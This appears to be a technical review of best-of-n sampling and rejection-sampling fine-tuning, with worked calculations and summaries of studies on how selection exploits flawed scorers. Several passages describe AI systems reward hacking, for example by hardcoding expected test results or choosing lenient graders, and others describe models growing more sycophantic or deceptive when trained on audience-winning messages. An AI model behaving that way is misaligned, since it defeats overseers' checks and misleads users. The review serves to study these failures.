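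Wahi's imaginary model with five outputs is small enough to calculate exactly. The two scorers differ only in which outputs they overrate.

| Output | Probability | True score | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Best-of-n returns a given output with probability p^n − q^n, where p is the total probability of outputs that score no higher than it and q is the total probability of outputs that score lower. For output c under scorer A, this is 0.96^n − 0.80^n. Averaging the true scores with these probabilities as weights gives the following results.

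| Draws (n) | Average true score with A | Average true score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.000 |
| 64 | 0.354 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.000 |

With scorer A, eight draws produce output c more than half the time but don't often produce e. With 64 draws, d or e is selected 93% of the time. Scorer B's flaw affects the model's most common output, so that output is selected three times out of four with only two draws.

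For both scorers, quality rises and then falls with rank. According to Khalaf and colleagues' table, both should therefore show a gain and then a loss as the number of draws increases. But the formula's peak for scorer B is at about half a draw, so quality only falls as the number of draws increases from one.

Gentler selection does not help with scorer B either. B's scores correlate negatively with the true scores across the model's ordinary outputs, so even a slight shift towards higher-scoring outputs lowers quality. Wahi also tried a method, meant to resemble rewriting a prompt, that can shift the five probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. It also ended at a true score of 0.042, while the proxy score rose to 0.870. Steep selection causes the losses with scorer A, but the only ways to avoid the losses with scorer B are to use a better score or not to select at all.

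### Coverage and the price of extra draws

Developers rarely know the true scores they would need to calculate curves like these. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers can guarantee if they know only the scorer's average error. It measures regret, the shortfall in average true score compared with a target way of answering. The guarantee also depends on coverage, C, which measures how rarely the original model gives the target's answers. If the target is a single answer that the model gives once in 20 tries, C is 20.

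For true scores between 0 and 1, and up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows, because best-of-n can make any output up to n times likelier, including those on which the scorer's error is concentrated. With C = 20, ε = 0.001 and the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.17 at 1,000 draws, 0.10 at about 4,200 and 0.32 at 100,000.

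These are worst-case figures, and a scorer with harmless noise will do far better. But Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret grows like ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, so the second term isn't just an artefact of the proof. Best-of-n also gains less than it could from a better scorer. Ignoring logarithms, reducing ε a thousandfold improves its best guarantee only a hundredfold, while the best possible method's guarantee improves a thousandfold.

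They trace this weakness to the fact that raising n both widens the search and increases reliance on the score. Their alternative separates these effects. It sets a threshold and returns each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold, so no answer's advantage can grow without limit. For a given level of caution, the guarantee then holds for every sufficiently large n.

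### Softening the choice

A simpler way to separate search from trust is soft best-of-n. The developer draws n candidates as before but picks candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(β·s_i/σ) / Σ_j exp(β·s_j/σ)

where s_i is the candidate's proxy score, σ is a typical spread of scores among candidates, and β sets the sharpness. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0 in units of σ, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9% at β = 1, but 98%, 2% and almost zero at β = 4. An experimenter can thus hold both the scorer and the number of candidates fixed and vary only the selection intensity.

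Khalaf and colleagues showed that sharpness is best when proxy rank and true score have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns. Sharper selection helps as long as higher-ranked answers are still better on average, and hurts once they are worse. Finding this point requires true scores for a sample of answers. In one of their tests, which used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, proxy and true score agreed except among the top 5%, where the order was reversed. With about 50 or more draws, the best sharpness gave a true score roughly 10% higher than plain best-of-n.

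With reward models trained for the study, softening recovered the peak of the curve and avoided the later decline. When a reward model was at odds with the true score throughout, the best sharpness was zero, meaning no selection. Softening therefore limits the damage from a flawed score. The reward model still overrates the same answers, but the developer acts on its scores less often.

Soft selection gives up some improvement when the scorer is good. With a perfect scorer and bell-shaped scores, the best of 75 candidates gains 2.40 standard deviations, while soft selection at β = 1 gains a little under 1. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* likewise finds in theory that, without scoring errors, softening only adds a term proportional to 1/β to the bound on regret. The paper's experiment compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with another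 language model judging harmlessness. With the weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled test by deliberately adding errors to the scorer. In most studies, the scorer's errors are whatever training left behind.

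A model controlled a simulated robot, turning camera images and a verbal instruction into short sequences of arm movements for tasks such as placing an apple on a plate or handing over a can without touching obstacles or a person's hand. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 sequences. A physics simulator predicted the first five steps of each one and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then planned again.

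Khattar and colleagues compared an accurate simulator with three faulty ones. One added random errors of about 10 centimetres to predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The faults affected only the scoring, not the world in which the robot acted. Each setting had 600 attempts, ten for each of 60 task cases. "Safe completion" in the table means finishing the task without breaking any safety rule.

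| Simulator used for scoring | Plain best of 75: safe completion | Plain best of 75: violations | Softened choice: safe completion | Softened choice: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 7.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a rule in 10.3%, so plain selection with a faulty simulator was still slightly better than none. Over the whole benchmark, the faults mostly cancelled gains that an accurate simulator would have produced.

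Some groups of tasks did show a reversal. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. However, Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, and the predicted score also fell, whereas in the usual pattern the proxy rises while the true score falls. A frying-pan task fits that pattern better. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy simulator but reached 100% completion with the accurate one.

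The clearest evidence is the increase in unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe. In a subset of 40 cases, as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 75, the number of decisions with such a movement rose from 95 to 161 when positions were noisy, from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. The flaw is rare, but a longer list of candidates is more likely to include a movement that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. No filter based on the simulator's predictions can remove these movements.

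Softening improved both measures for all three faults, but no single β was best for both measures under every fault. For the two arm faults, β = 0.5 removed most of the gain from selection, and the settings that worked still strongly favored the top-scoring candidate. At β = 16, a candidate one standard deviation below the top is about nine million times less likely to win than the top candidate, while one a tenth of a standard deviation below is only about five times less likely. Softening therefore mattered mainly when several candidates had nearly equal scores.

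The improvements are also uncertain, because with 600 attempts per setting, the 90% confidence intervals for 48.7% and 53.0% overlap. Oddly, softened selection with a faulty simulator completed more tasks safely than plain selection with the accurate one. This may be chance, or it may be because even the accurate simulator simulated only five steps ahead in tasks of up to 200 steps, so its score was also a flawed proxy for finishing the task.

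Khattar and colleagues also tried to correct the score by fitting new weights for safety and progress, but the correction didn't always help. On the hardest tasks near people with the over-responsive arm, it removed the decline at large n. With the under-responsive arm, it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across 57 held-out cases. For the noisy simulator, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and violations went up.

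### Correcting the score or limiting the draws

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had more success with a correction that depends on the individual answer. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers. When the network predicts these signals badly, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. The corrected score is

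corrected score = reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The rule still returns the top candidate out of as many as 512, so selection is as strict as before and only the score has changed.

| Test | Selection by reward model: peak | At 512 draws | With penalty: peak | At 512 draws | Penalty alone: peak | At 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
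| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On the grade-school problems, a better score removed most of the damage at 512 draws. It also raised the peak, which softening did not do in Khalaf and colleagues' tests. This is strong evidence that the score, rather than the strictness of selection, caused most of the loss. On the two harder tests, the reward model was so unreliable that the penalty alone worked best, which amounts to choosing the most familiar-looking answer.

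Part of the penalty's benefit may come simply from favouring short, properly formatted answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different question, the penalty raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. A rule that favours familiar answers could also reject good unusual ones and so narrow the range of answers, but the study measured only accuracy. Its main comparison used reward models that best-of-n could exploit, so it shows little about how much harm the penalty does when the scorer is good.

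Gui and colleagues' tail calibration gives a better idea of that loss. They split answers whose correctness they could check into two halves. On one half, they tested whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were more accurate than average. If not, they capped the number of draws at whatever had worked best on that half; otherwise they left it at 32. They then measured the result on the other half.

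Over 65 combinations of task and reward model, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over plain best-of-32, and a form of soft best-of-n raised it by 0.68. In the six combinations where the reward model's highest scores were unreliable, the gains were 9.24 and 9.16 points, so drawing fewer answers worked as well as drawing 32 and choosing softly. These averages imply that on the other 59 combinations, softening lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points and the cap had almost no effect. The cap has the advantage of not interfering with good scorers, but it requires answers with known correctness, and a scorer that passes the test at 32 draws may still fail at 1,000.

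## Repeated fine-tuning on selected samples

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model, so selecting a flawed answer does not make similar answers more likely later. If developers then train the model on the selected answers, it produces similar flawed answers more often. These make up a larger share of the next round's candidates, so the effects of selection accumulate over successive rounds.

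### How rejection sampling fine-tuning works

In each round of rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers sample several answers to each of many prompts, score them and train the model on the answers that score best. They can repeat this, each time starting from the newest model. The method is now widely used, as Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) note in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, and developers also use it to prepare models for reinforcement learning.

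Some developers use a pass/fail filter, which keeps every answer a checker accepts, such as every program that passes its tests. Others keep the highest-scoring of k answers to each prompt, however good or bad the rest were.

Filtering answers with a fixed pass/fail test and keeping the best of every four have different effects after the first round. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers pass the test, and the model learns to imitate those perfectly. Each passing answer becomes four times as likely. In the second round every answer passes, so the filter removes nothing and the model stops changing. Keeping the best of four also makes the very best answers about four times as likely in the first round, but it discards three of every four answers in every later round too, even if all four would pass the test.

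A pass/fail filter therefore limits the damage from a rare error in the checker. If one answer in a thousand is wrong but passes, the share of such answers in this example rises to 0.4% and stays there, whereas under best-of-4 it can keep growing.

### Why rounds multiply

How fast it grows follows from a short calculation. Rank all the answers that the original model could give to a prompt from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer ranks at or below some level u with probability u. The best of k answers ranks at or below u only if all k of them do, which has probability u^k. If the model learns to reproduce the winners perfectly, u^k also describes the ordinary answers of the new model. The best of k of those ranks at or below u with probability (u^k)^k, or u^(k²), and after t rounds the probability is

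u^(k^t)

A single round of best-of-n gives exactly the same result when n = k^t. Six rounds of best-of-4 produce the same model as one round of best-of-4,096 but need only 24 samples per prompt.

By the same rule, four rounds of best-of-2 gain 1.77 standard deviations, the same as one round of best-of-16. The earlier figure of 2.26 holds only if the variants differ as much in every round as in the first. Pure imitation only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, so the variants differ less with each round.

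The table shows what happens to the rare flaw from the previous section over six rounds of best-of-4. The flawed output appears once in a thousand answers and gets the top score, but its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Share of flawed outputs | Average true score (standard deviations above the original average) |
|---|---|---|---|
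| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.4% | 1.02 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 6% | 2.07 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 23% | 1.74 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 64% | −0.12 |
| 6 | Best of 4,096 | 98% | −1.91 |

As long as the flaw is rare, the share of answers that have it roughly quadruples each round. A developer who reviewed the model after two rounds would find clearly better answers, with one or two bad ones in a hundred. After three more rounds, most answers are bad and the average answer is worse than it was at the start.

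This calculation counts against the view that steep selection is itself the problem. Six rounds of best-of-4, three of best-of-16, two of best-of-64 and one of best-of-4,096 all produce the same model, with the same share of flawed outputs. If gentle and steep pipelines with the same k^t produce different models, the cause must be something the calculation leaves out.

The calculation ignores that models imitate imperfectly and that training sets are finite. With 500 winners in the first round, about two should contain the flaw, but there is a 14% chance that none do, in which case the model may lose the flaw by luck. A real model also generalises from the examples it sees, so it can start giving answers that the original model would practically never have given. The calculation also assumes independent draws, no ties and no older data in the training set. Finally, it assumes one unchanging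 scorer whose highest-rated answer is always selected, which is plainly wrong when people do the choosing.

### When the choice is noisy

The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request and lets them enlarge the one they like, and a public training set called JourneyDB contains pictures that users picked in this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when developers train each new model on such choices. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much users like it. This is soft best-of-n with a fixed sharpness. If the next model learns the picked outputs perfectly, the probability of x changes from one round to the next by

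p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average of K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the K−1 rivals)

with the average taken over rivals that the current model might produce. The fraction without the K in front is never more than 1, so no output can become more than K times likelier in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues then proved a lower limit on the progress per round:

E_(t+1)[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K−1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*)

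Here E_t and Var_t are the average and variance over the outputs in round t, and r* is the highest reward the original model can achieve. The bound applies to the average of e^r, which gives extra weight to high rewards, rather than to the average of r. As in the breeder's equation, the guaranteed gain depends on variation and is zero without it.

The average of e^r can never exceed e^(r*), where r* is the maximum reward, so the gains over all rounds add up to a finite total. Because the variance in each round produces that round's gain, the variance must shrink to zero, and in the limit every output has the maximum reward.

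The outputs can still vary. If the original model already gives top-reward outputs with some positive probability, the loop converges to the original model restricted to those outputs, in their original proportions. How much variety remains therefore depends on how finely the reward separates outputs. If it only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, all the different right answers get the top reward and can remain. If it also ranks one right answer slightly above another, the loop eventually removes the lower-ranked one.

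The factor (K−1)/K shows why showing users more candidates helps so little. It is 1/2 for two candidates and 3/4 for four, and it can never exceed 1, so going from four candidates to an unlimited number raises the guaranteed gain by at most a third. The limit comes from the noise in people's choices. With a great many candidates the rivals average out, and the update becomes

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / E_t[e^r]

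With many candidates, each round of fine-tuning multiplies an output's likelihood relative to one that scores a reward point lower by e, or about 2.7. Adding still more candidates does not change this factor, because it does not make the user more discerning. Repeating the process does increase the advantage, which grows by a factor of e^t after t rounds.

When the choice among candidates is noisy, extra rounds of fine-tuning keep helping after extra candidates have stopped. For example, if a rare output is one point better than all the rest, one round with four candidates makes it 1.9 times more likely, and one round with unlimited candidates makes it 2.7 times more likely. Two rounds with four candidates make it 3.6 times more likely. Under strict best-of-k, candidates and rounds can replace each other, because the effect depends only on k^t, where k is the number of candidates per round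 and t is the number of rounds.

Under the large-K rule, repeated retraining produces the same distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p_0(x)·e^(t·r(x)), where p_0 is the original model. Reinforcement learning that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from p_0 gives x a probability proportional to p_0(x)·e^(r(x)/β). The two match when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of retraining on users' favourites are equivalent to one complete run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.1, even though nobody chose a penalty or specified a reward. Each further round weakens the implied penalty. If the training data consist entirely of favourites, the only way to keep the penalty strong is to stop early.

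### Mixing in reference data

Developers can also limit the drift by adding data from a fixed source, such as human-made pictures or samples from the original model, to every round. Suppose the selected outputs make up a share c of the training data. In one round, selection makes any output at most K times as likely, but it affects only the share c, so at most a factor of c·K carries over to the next round. If c is less than 1/K, this factor is below 1 and the growth levels off.

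With four candidates and a selected share of 20%, Ferbach and colleagues' result limits the divergence from the reference data to 1.39 nats, no matter how many rounds follow. No output becomes more than four times as likely as in the reference data. The argument also applies to strict best-of-4, so the flaw from the table would never exceed 0.4%. With a selected share of 50%, the same flaw would settle at about 46%.

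Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator ten times on its own selected pictures, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. They then rewarded confidence in any class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes grew increasingly unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The theoretical guarantee does not cover such a mix when selecting among three or more candidates, so its conditions appear stricter than necessary.

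*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to users with differing tastes and arrives at the same threshold. If reference data make up more than 1 − 1/K of the mix, the loop settles on a single distribution wherever it starts, and limited changes in the reward have only a limited effect on the result. Without reference data, such changes can alter where the loop ends. For example, if two pictures tie for the highest reward, both remain, but a tiny bonus for one eventually eliminates the other.

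In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) considered a loop in which some of the people choosing samples use a different score from the real users, perhaps because a competitor has paid them to. The users' own reward still rises if the two scores are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, that rise is no longer guaranteed, even when real data are mixed in.

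The correlation has to hold among the outputs the model currently produces, which change from round to round. In the table above, the scorer agrees with the true score on nearly every output at first, but the correlation is negative once flawed outputs are common. A developer who checked the scorer only before the first round would have found little wrong with it.

### Does self-training narrow a model in practice?

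With k = 1 there is no selection, and since 1^t = 1, the calculation predicts no change over any number of rounds. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested this case and found severe narrowing. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 documents, Mitchell fine-tuned it on 40 of them, and the new model wrote the next 80. Mitchell repeated this process for six rounds. In one series, the 40 documents were chosen at random. In the others, Mitchell kept either the 40 with the least repetition or the 40 in which the model had been most uncertain about its next word.

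Mitchell measured variety by an entropy rate, which is high when a text rarely repeats its own phrases. After six rounds, the rate was 0.79 bits per word with random selection, 1.16 with selection for uncertainty and 1.43 with selection for low repetition. Compared with random selection, selecting the least repetitive half gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary. Selecting for uncertainty gave no statistically reliable gain on either measure. After one round, the documents differed so little in uncertainty that ranking them by it was close to choosing at random.

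All three series kept half the documents, so the share kept cannot explain the differences between them. The narrowing came from repeated imitation of a small sample, and selection with a suitable score slowed it. Forty documents per round is very little, though, and a company that trains on millions of answers may see much slower decay. Accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning fell from 73% to about 65% in all three series, so greater variety did not preserve the model's abilities.

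A single round of self-training does not reliably reduce the variety of a model's output. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) fine-tuned a model on five of its own unfiltered answers to each programming problem and compared the structure of the working programs it wrote before and after. Structural variety, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.072 to 0.043 on one set of problems but rose slightly on two others, from 0.051 to 0.058 and from 0.057 to 0.073.

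Changing how the model produced the five answers had a far larger effect. The researchers showed the model its earlier attempts and asked for a different solution each time, then removed those attempts from the training examples. Variety rose to between 0.26 and 0.31. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose by 11 to 13 percentage points, although its success rate on a single attempt fell by 2 to 6 points. Filtering out wrong answers before training made relatively little difference.

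Gurung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with very hard programming problems, which the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. A filter for correct answers keeps about 3% or less of the attempts at these problems, which is steep selection when measured by the share kept. They measured the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, on two sets of problems that they had not used for training.

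| Training data | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 6.5% |
| Correct answers from 4 deliberately varied samples | 15.5% or 17.5% |
| Wrong answers from 4 deliberately varied samples | 12.8% or 14.8% |

The paired figures are for two ways of getting varied samples. In both, the model plans several approaches to the problem and then writes an answer for each. It arranges the approaches as a tree of decisions in the first and as a list in the second.

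On these two sets, ordinary self-training did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve, but it hardly widened it. On a third set, which resembled the training problems, the range may have narrowed. Success on a single attempt rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. A pass/fail filter keeps the same share of samples whether 64 are drawn or 4, so comparing the two tests the effect of more data rather than stricter selection. The comparison suggests that more answers of the same kind add little.

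When the answers were varied, models trained on correct answers still did better than those trained on wrong ones. Selection was therefore useful in these experiments, but the variety of the sampled answers limited how much it could help.

The clearest evidence that steeper selection reduces variety comes from image generation. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 by reinforcement learning against a model of people's preferences. For each prompt, the generator produced twice as many images as the training used. One version of the training kept images with similar rewards and dropped the outliers, while another kept images with widely spread rewards. At equal reward, the version that kept similar rewards preserved between 9% and 31% more diversity, depending on the measure.

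Liu and colleagues use "reward-concentrated" to mean that the images in a group have similar rewards, not that they are the best images. Dropping the outliers removes unusually good images as well as unusually bad ones, so this is gentler selection. Both versions used the same scorer, and at equal reward, steeper selection left less variety. This comparison comes close to the test that would separate the two hypotheses about steepness and scoring.

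The result may not fully apply to rejection sampling fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from low-reward images, which fine-tuning on selected samples does not do directly. The version with widely spread rewards was also designed to seek out extremes, so ordinary training probably loses less. The study measured quality only by the reward itself, so it cannot show whether gentler selection also led to less exploitation of the scorer.

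### A sweep from 1 to 16 candidates

Africa and Mani (2026) held the training fixed and varied only k to test whether steeper selection makes a model exploit its scorer more. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* studies methods that train a model to agree with itself, often by choosing among its own answers. The experiments used models that had deliberately been made to misbehave. For the sweep over k, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reward hack, which means getting a high mark without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test results or by picking the most lenient grader.

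The misbehaving model then wrote k candidate answers to each new prompt, a selection rule picked one, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on the picked answers. They ran one round for each k, with no selection at k = 1, and used three selection rules. Self-confidence picks the answer to which the model gives the highest average probability. Diverse decoding generates candidates by different sampling methods, and a separate ranking model picks one. Self-rewarding has the model grade its own answers.

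| Selection rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

The figures are changes in the rate of reward hacking, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. Training without selection gave the best result for diverse decoding and self-rewarding, and nearly the best for self-confidence. None of the rules shows a steady trend. With self-rewarding, the improvement shrank as k rose to 8, which would fit the idea that steeper selection does harm, but it partly recovered at 16.

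Africa and Mani proved that if selection affects misbehaviour, it should do so in a consistent direction. Best-of-k increases misbehaviour, more so for larger k, if misbehaviour is more common among higher-scoring answers, and reduces it if it is less common among them. To see which applied, they sorted candidates into ten bands by score and measured the share of misbehaving answers in each band. In most cases the bands differed by less than 10 percentage points. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the share ranged only from 47% to 56%. Higher-scoring answers were hardly more or less aligned than the rest, so selecting by score could not have changed much.

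The sizes of the changes are less reliable than the pattern. The paper gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this sweep but about 76% for the same kind of model elsewhere. In a related test with the same stated starting rate, it reports a fall of 39 percentage points, which is impossible. Most figures in the table are multiples of about 2.4, which suggests that each run had only around 40 scored answers, so neighbouring values may differ by a single answer. The sweep shows no strong effect of k, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

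If selection did not reduce the reward hacking, training on the model's own answers to new prompts probably did. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned each of four models on its single most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7.1 points on average. The improvement was larger when an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model supplied half of the answers, but it almost disappeared when an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model did. The researchers suspect that the change in the overall mix of training answers is responsible, but they consider the full explanation an open question.

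This makes many before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. A developer who fine-tunes on the best of 16 answers and finds a changed model will naturally attribute the change to selection, when fine-tuning on one unselected answer per prompt might have done the same. Only a run with k = 1, on the same prompts and with the same number of training answers, can separate the two effects. The sweep also does not show that strict selection is safe. Stricter selection on a score should not change how common a kind of misbehaviour is if the two are unrelated, but the theorem still applies when they are related.

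Training on selected samples may make models more sycophantic. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average with the unselected control, but rose by 4.2 points when models were trained on their most confident answer out of three. When an independent reward model chose among the candidates, as in ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average. The comparison with the control is confounded because the control used each model's most likely answer, while most selection methods drew their candidates at random. In direct pairwise tests against the control, only one selection method produced a statistically reliable increase.

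Model size may also matter. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell and rose by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit flaws more coherently and that such answers may score higher, but the 9-point spread between the score bands looks too small to explain a 23-point rise. They varied k only for reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether stricter selection would have made either of these increases larger.

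## Fine-tuning on messages that win an audience

Africa and Mani's theorem implies that even mild selection makes a misbehaviour more common if answers that show it tend to score higher. Deceptive answers can score higher when the audience cannot check facts, because a seller who invents an attractive detail may beat one who sticks to the truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether fine-tuning a model on the messages that win over an audience makes it more deceptive.

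### Two messages and twenty simulated people

The three tasks were to write a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions were to write an appealing message that stayed faithful to the source.

El and Zou had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B each write two messages for every training item. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with short biographies, each of whom chose one message. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on its messages that most of the 20 preferred, together with the reasoning it had written beforehand, for one epoch (a single pass through the data). This is one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning with best-of-2, which applies the least selection of any form of best-of-n.

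A variant called text feedback also uses the thoughts that each simulated person wrote down before choosing. The model learns to imitate the winner and to predict all 20 comments, by minimising

loss = −log P(winner | source) − Σ log P(comment | source, both messages)

The model can learn from the comments which detail won the vote. But the comments also expose it to 20 passages of GPT-4o-mini's prose per item, so it may change by imitating its audience as well as through selection. Training on winners alone therefore shows the effect of selection more clearly.

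### Gains and harms side by side

On the test items, the trained and untrained models competed before the same simulated audience. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked every message for harms by answering a fixed question, which El and Zou call a probe. In the table, a win rate of 50% means no improvement, and the percentages in brackets are relative changes.

| Model and task | Win rate: winners only / with comments | Harm | Before training | Winners only | With comments |
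|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.1% / 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Llama, sales | 56.3% / 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Qwen, elections | 52.4% / 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Llama, elections | 54.2% / 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
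| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Qwen, social media | 55.4% / 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Llama, social media | 52.8% / 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

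Nine of the ten harms rose under both methods, but the largest relative increases started from very low rates. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and its sales win rate barely moved. Llama's pitches won 56% of their contests after training on winners, while its misrepresentation rate rose by only 0.13 percentage points. Even if all the extra misleading pitches won, they would add less than 0.1 points to the win rate. Almost all of Llama's success in sales must have come from changes the probe did not flag.

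The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than this. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different models. The gain is from Llama trained on winners only, and the rise is from Llama trained with comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

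El and Zou tested only one case on people, Llama's sales pitches after training with comments, and the gain in persuasiveness carried over. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. Their significance test (p = 0.00016) treats all 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. If judgments of the same pair correlate at 0.1, the result shrinks from 3.8 standard errors to about 2.3, which is still more than chance would usually produce. Participants said only which product they would rather buy, so the test doesn't show whether false claims persuaded them.

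### How far to trust the harm figures

The probes measure less than their names imply. The "disinformation" probe flags any number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source. It flagged a trained model for writing that a bombing killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths. It would miss an invented quotation, and it might flag a true figure that the model had learned in training. The "populism" probe flags charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which need not be false.

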